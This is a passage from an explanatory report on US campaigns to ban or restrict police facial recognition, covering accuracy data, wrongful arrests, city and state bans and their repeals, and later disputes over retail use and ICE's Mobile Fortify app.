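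The ACLU accepts part of the criticism. ACLU of Wisconsin's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* states that the framework "allows for the use of surveillance technologies" after public review. Marlow called the approach imperfect in the way democracy is, but thought it gave people a real chance to reject a tool. Southerland found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping police technology, apart from outright bans. He would still keep them, because opponents can use what police disclose. Oakland's residents are an example, since the figure of 638 million captures comes from a report that the ordinance requires.

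Police and their supporters complain that reviews delay useful tools and take officers away from investigations, which was part of the case for Proposition E. Lurie and other San Francisco leaders say that plate readers have reduced crime, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026). If they are right, delaying such tools does harm, but there seems to be no good estimate of how many investigations reviews have held up.

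All four ordinances that Southerland studied let police skip the process in an emergency, and in practice departments kept their existing tools during reviews that lasted years. In Oakland, the council approved the Flock contract about two months after the commission's vote, but the city then left it unsigned for at least eight more months, so the review was not the slowest part.

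## How did campaigns to ban or restrict facial recognition fare?

Campaigners persuaded more than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions to ban police use of facial recognition, but Congress never passed the federal ban or moratorium they wanted. Virginia and New Orleans reversed their bans in 2022, and California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Some companies and universities also said they would avoid the technology, but most of those statements were not binding.

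Campaigners argued that facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups, putting them at greater risk of false accusation. They also argued that even if it never made a mistake, a government or company could use it to follow everyone. "If it were 100% accurate, it would be horrifying," said Alex Marthews of the privacy group Restore The Fourth in Fight for the Future's *First-of-its-Kind Letter Calls for Ban on Private and Corporate Use* (2021).

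Better software and stricter police procedures could reduce the errors, so regulation might reasonably satisfy someone who worries only about false accusations. Fight for the Future rejected regulation because these changes would not stop mass tracking, while the ACLU of Massachusetts eventually accepted a good deal of it.

### How often the software is wrong

The best evidence on errors comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests algorithms that developers submit. In December 2019, NIST published results for 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, the kind that unlocks a phone, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. The gap varied by algorithm, and some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces.

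Campaigners tended to quote the larger figures without saying which task they applied to, for example in an article in The Nation that MediaJustice republished. Police use one-to-many matching when they search a database for an unknown suspect. NIST found more false matches for African American women in this type of search, but not with every algorithm, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. These findings support the complaint about unequal errors, but they give weaker support for a permanent ban.

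The software has since become much more accurate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the error rate in NIST's mugshot searches fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. The best system missed a correct match about once in 2,000 searches, at a setting that produced a false match about once in 300.

The gap between groups is harder to judge. Among the ten best systems, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. That figure may overstate the effect of race, because photographs from different countries can differ in cameras and lighting. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that the racial gap in practice was about 1.5 times, but the company has an interest in a low number. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest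 based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* also reports very small differences for NIST's top-ranked algorithms.

NIST's demographic tests do not cover the pictures police often have, such as a blurred still from a shop camera with half the face hidden. When NIST replaced mugshots with kiosk photographs of modestly lower quality, the miss rate of the system that did best on mugshots rose from about one in 500 to one in 30.

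### Wrongful arrests

Fifteen wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches were publicly known in the United States by June 2026, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists put the number at "at least nine" as of March. The higher count is better supported, because Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, named 14 of the people that spring, with places and dates. Most of the people in the known cases are Black.

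The number is at least 16 if one adds Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. His case is in Kentucky, which is not among the states the ACLU listed in June. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). This is an early ruling by one trial judge, so it does not bind other courts.

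A false match can mislead witnesses as well as police. The software looks for similar faces, so an innocent person it picks out will often resemble the suspect. If police then put that person's photograph in a lineup beside people who look less like the suspect, the witness is likely to choose it. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to such lineups.

Robert Dillon's case shows how much other evidence police can ignore. He lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where someone had tried to lure a child. An employee picked him from a lineup, and police obtained a warrant. According to the ACLU, they did not tell the court that another employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that a search of license plate readers, another surveillance tool, had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant.

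*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described another arrest by Jacksonville officers, which cost the man $45,000. He is probably the North Carolina resident, jailed for three months, whom the ACLU had mentioned in June, so his case may not add to the total.

Many departments already tell officers to treat a facial recognition match only as a lead. Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that officers routinely ignore this instruction. Detroit adopted a stricter rule when it settled a suit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Its officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. Rules like these could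 have prevented several of the known wrongful arrests without a ban.

### The case for police use

Police say the software helps them solve serious crimes. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has used a tool that includes facial recognition to identify child victims of sex trafficking. The 16 known mistakes nationwide look few compared with thousands of arrests, and a ban could leave some dangerous people free.

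But an arrest does not always mean that police solved the crime. Miami's police ran about 2,500 facial recognition searches, which led to at least 186 arrests and at least 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that the technology had been used. There have therefore probably been more wrongful arrests than are known, since people cannot challenge a match they do not know about. There seems to be no good estimate of how many of these cases police would have solved without the technology.

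A New York police spokesman denied that the department had made any false arrests based on facial recognition matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the department's April 2025 arrest of Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

### The Massachusetts campaign

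The ACLU of Massachusetts launched its "Press Pause on Face Surveillance" campaign in June 2019, seeking city bans on government use of facial recognition and a statewide moratorium.

Somerville's council voted unanimously for a ban later that month, the first on the East Coast. The ACLU's *Somerville Becomes First East Coast City to Ban Government Use* also announced a poll in which 79% of Massachusetts voters, including half of Republicans, supported a moratorium. The ACLU commissioned the poll, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

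In October the affiliate ran a test in which facial recognition software misidentified 27 professional athletes from New England. Players from the Patriots and the Celtics later joined the call for regulation. The test was good publicity, but the results of such tests depend heavily on the software's settings. In a national ACLU test, Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80% instead of the 99% the company recommended for police. The ACLU replied that a system this inaccurate at its default setting, sold with too little guidance, was dangerous.

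Brookline and Northampton passed bans in December 2019, and Cambridge and Springfield followed early in 2020. In June 2020, a month after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, Boston became the largest city on the East Coast with a ban. Easthampton passed one that July and Worcester in December 2021, bringing the number of Massachusetts municipalities with bans to eight. The bans apply only to local government, so the State Police can still run searches.

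The state legislature tried to go much further in its 2020 police reform bill, but Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign a near-total ban. The compromise he signed that December generally requires police to get a court order before asking the State Police, the Registry of Motor Vehicles or the FBI to run a search, with exceptions for emergencies. The League of Women Voters of Massachusetts complained in its *Testimony submitted to the Joint Committee on the Judiciary* (2025) that the law still let other public agencies acquire their own systems and did not prohibit face surveillance in streets and parks.

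The law also created a special commission, which in March 2022 recommended letting police use facial recognition to investigate serious crimes, with safeguards for civil rights. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts (2023), the Attorney General's Office, the State Police and the NAACP endorsed the recommendations. The ACLU also called them "balanced". The campaign, which had begun by asking for a moratorium, now supported police use under strict rules.

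Two matching bills, H.1946 in the House and S.1053 in the Senate, would turn the recommendations into law. Only the State Police and the Registry could possess the software. Police would normally have seven days to notify anyone identified in a search, and defendants would receive the records of searches in their cases.

Even with police support, the proposal has stalled repeatedly. The legislature's judiciary committee endorsed a version in 2022, and a new draft absorbed the next version in February 2024. In the current session, the committee approved S.1053 in September 2025. A month later, it replaced H.1946 with a new draft, Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.4640* (2025), and sent the draft to the House Ways and Means Committee, where it remained on August 11, 2026. The Senate bill was in the Senate Ways and Means Committee in late May, according to Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill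 S.1053*. Formal sessions ended on July 31, and a single member can block a bill in the informal sessions that follow, so neither bill is likely to pass before the term ends in January 2027.

### Fight for the Future and the national campaign

In July 2019, Fight for the Future became the first national organization to demand a federal ban, according to its press release on Common Dreams. Visitors to its website could contact their local, state and federal lawmakers, and the group later added a map and a toolkit for local activists. More than 30 organizations joined the campaign, including two other documented MDF grantees, MediaJustice and Free Press. MediaJustice's Myaisha Hayes argued that facial recognition software would be especially dangerous for Black and brown communities.

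The campaign also pressured private institutions. Musicians including Tom Morello and Amanda Palmer supported its effort to keep face scanning out of concerts, according to Fight for the Future's *California Senate Passes Bill to Stop Facial Recognition in Police Body Cameras* (2019). More than 40 festivals said they would not use it. In early 2020, Fight for the Future and Students for Sensible Drug Policy asked nearly 100 universities about facial recognition. Fight for the Future reported that 45 were not using it and had no plans to, while more than 30 refused to comment or did not reply. The technology was still rare on American campuses, so most of the 45 did not have to change their practices to make this statement.

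Companies can easily abandon such statements. Axon, which makes police body cameras, said in 2019 that it could not ethically justify selling facial recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing facial recognition on Axon's cameras. Amazon has kept its promise for longer. In June 2020, it stopped offering its facial recognition software to American police for a year. It later extended the pause indefinitely, but could end it at any time.

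In April 2021 more than 20 groups, including Fight for the Future, MediaJustice and Demand Progress, called for a ban on private use as well. They considered consent an inadequate safeguard because a worker who must accept face scanning to keep a job has little choice. Their model was Portland, Oregon, then the only city with such a ban. Baltimore adopted a broad ban on private use later that year, but it expired at the end of 2022.

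Without a ban, regulators can act only after harm has occurred. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to flag supposed shoplifters, mostly in nonwhite neighborhoods. Its staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Federal regulators later barred the company for five years from using the technology in its stores.

Senator Edward Markey and three other Democrats introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in June 2021, with support from the ACLU (2021). It would have stopped federal use until Congress explicitly allowed it. The bill failed, as did versions introduced in 2020 and 2023. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) still described regulation as something Congress might or might not do. One pending bill it discusses would require yearly accuracy and bias tests for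 systems that police use, which is much less restrictive than a moratorium.

### The suit against Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells police access to a database of faces it has copied from the internet, and claims to hold more than 70 billion images. Steven Renderos, the executive director of MediaJustice, found photographs of himself from political events in the database. In 2021 he and other activists sued the company in Alameda County, California. He argued that people would be less willing to take part in politics if they knew police could use the database to identify them from a picture of a protest.

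In November 2022 the court rejected Clearview's request to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. It is unclear whether the suit has since ended in a judgment or a settlement. In May 2022 Clearview settled a separate ACLU case in Illinois, agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide, though most police departments could still buy it.

### Which bans lasted

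In June 2021 the ACLU listed 16 cities and counties and two states, Virginia and Vermont, that had prohibited police use of facial recognition. Five years later Yu and Wessler put the total at "more than 20". Even allowing for repeals, the total grew more slowly than in the first two years.

Virginia's ban lasted a year. A law that took effect in July 2021 barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorized it. In 2022, the legislature authorized it for a list of purposes, provided the software scored at least 98% in NIST's tests. Police still may not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, which is an important protection against wrongful arrest.

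New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council allowed police to use it in investigations of violent crime. In 2025 it emerged that officers had also been receiving live alerts from a private network of face-scanning cameras, which the council's rules did not allow.

California's moratorium took effect in January 2020 and was set to last three years, after which the legislature let it expire. Oregon and New Hampshire still ban facial recognition on police body cameras, according to the Congressional Research Service.

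San Francisco's facial recognition ban survived the changes voters made to the city's surveillance ordinance in 2024. But bans may not have ended use of the technology. The Nation reported that activists in Alameda County, which includes Oakland and Berkeley, had accused local police of systematically violating an existing ban.

### The dispute in 2026

The argument has since moved toward shops and federal agents. No known MDF grant was for work on these later disputes either.

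In May 2026 Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, adopted a law on businesses' use of facial recognition. New York City has a pending bill on its use in places open to the public, such as shops and theaters. The city already requires many businesses to post a sign if they collect customers' biometric data. That requirement did not prevent Madison Square Garden from using facial recognition in 2022 to identify and turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner.

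City bans on facial recognition do not bind federal agents. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to a Customs and Border Protection system, which compares it with stored images. ICE does not have to let people refuse, and the government keeps every photograph, including those of citizens, for 15 years. According to a lawsuit in Minnesota, ICE detained a US citizen after agents had repeatedly tried to scan his face.
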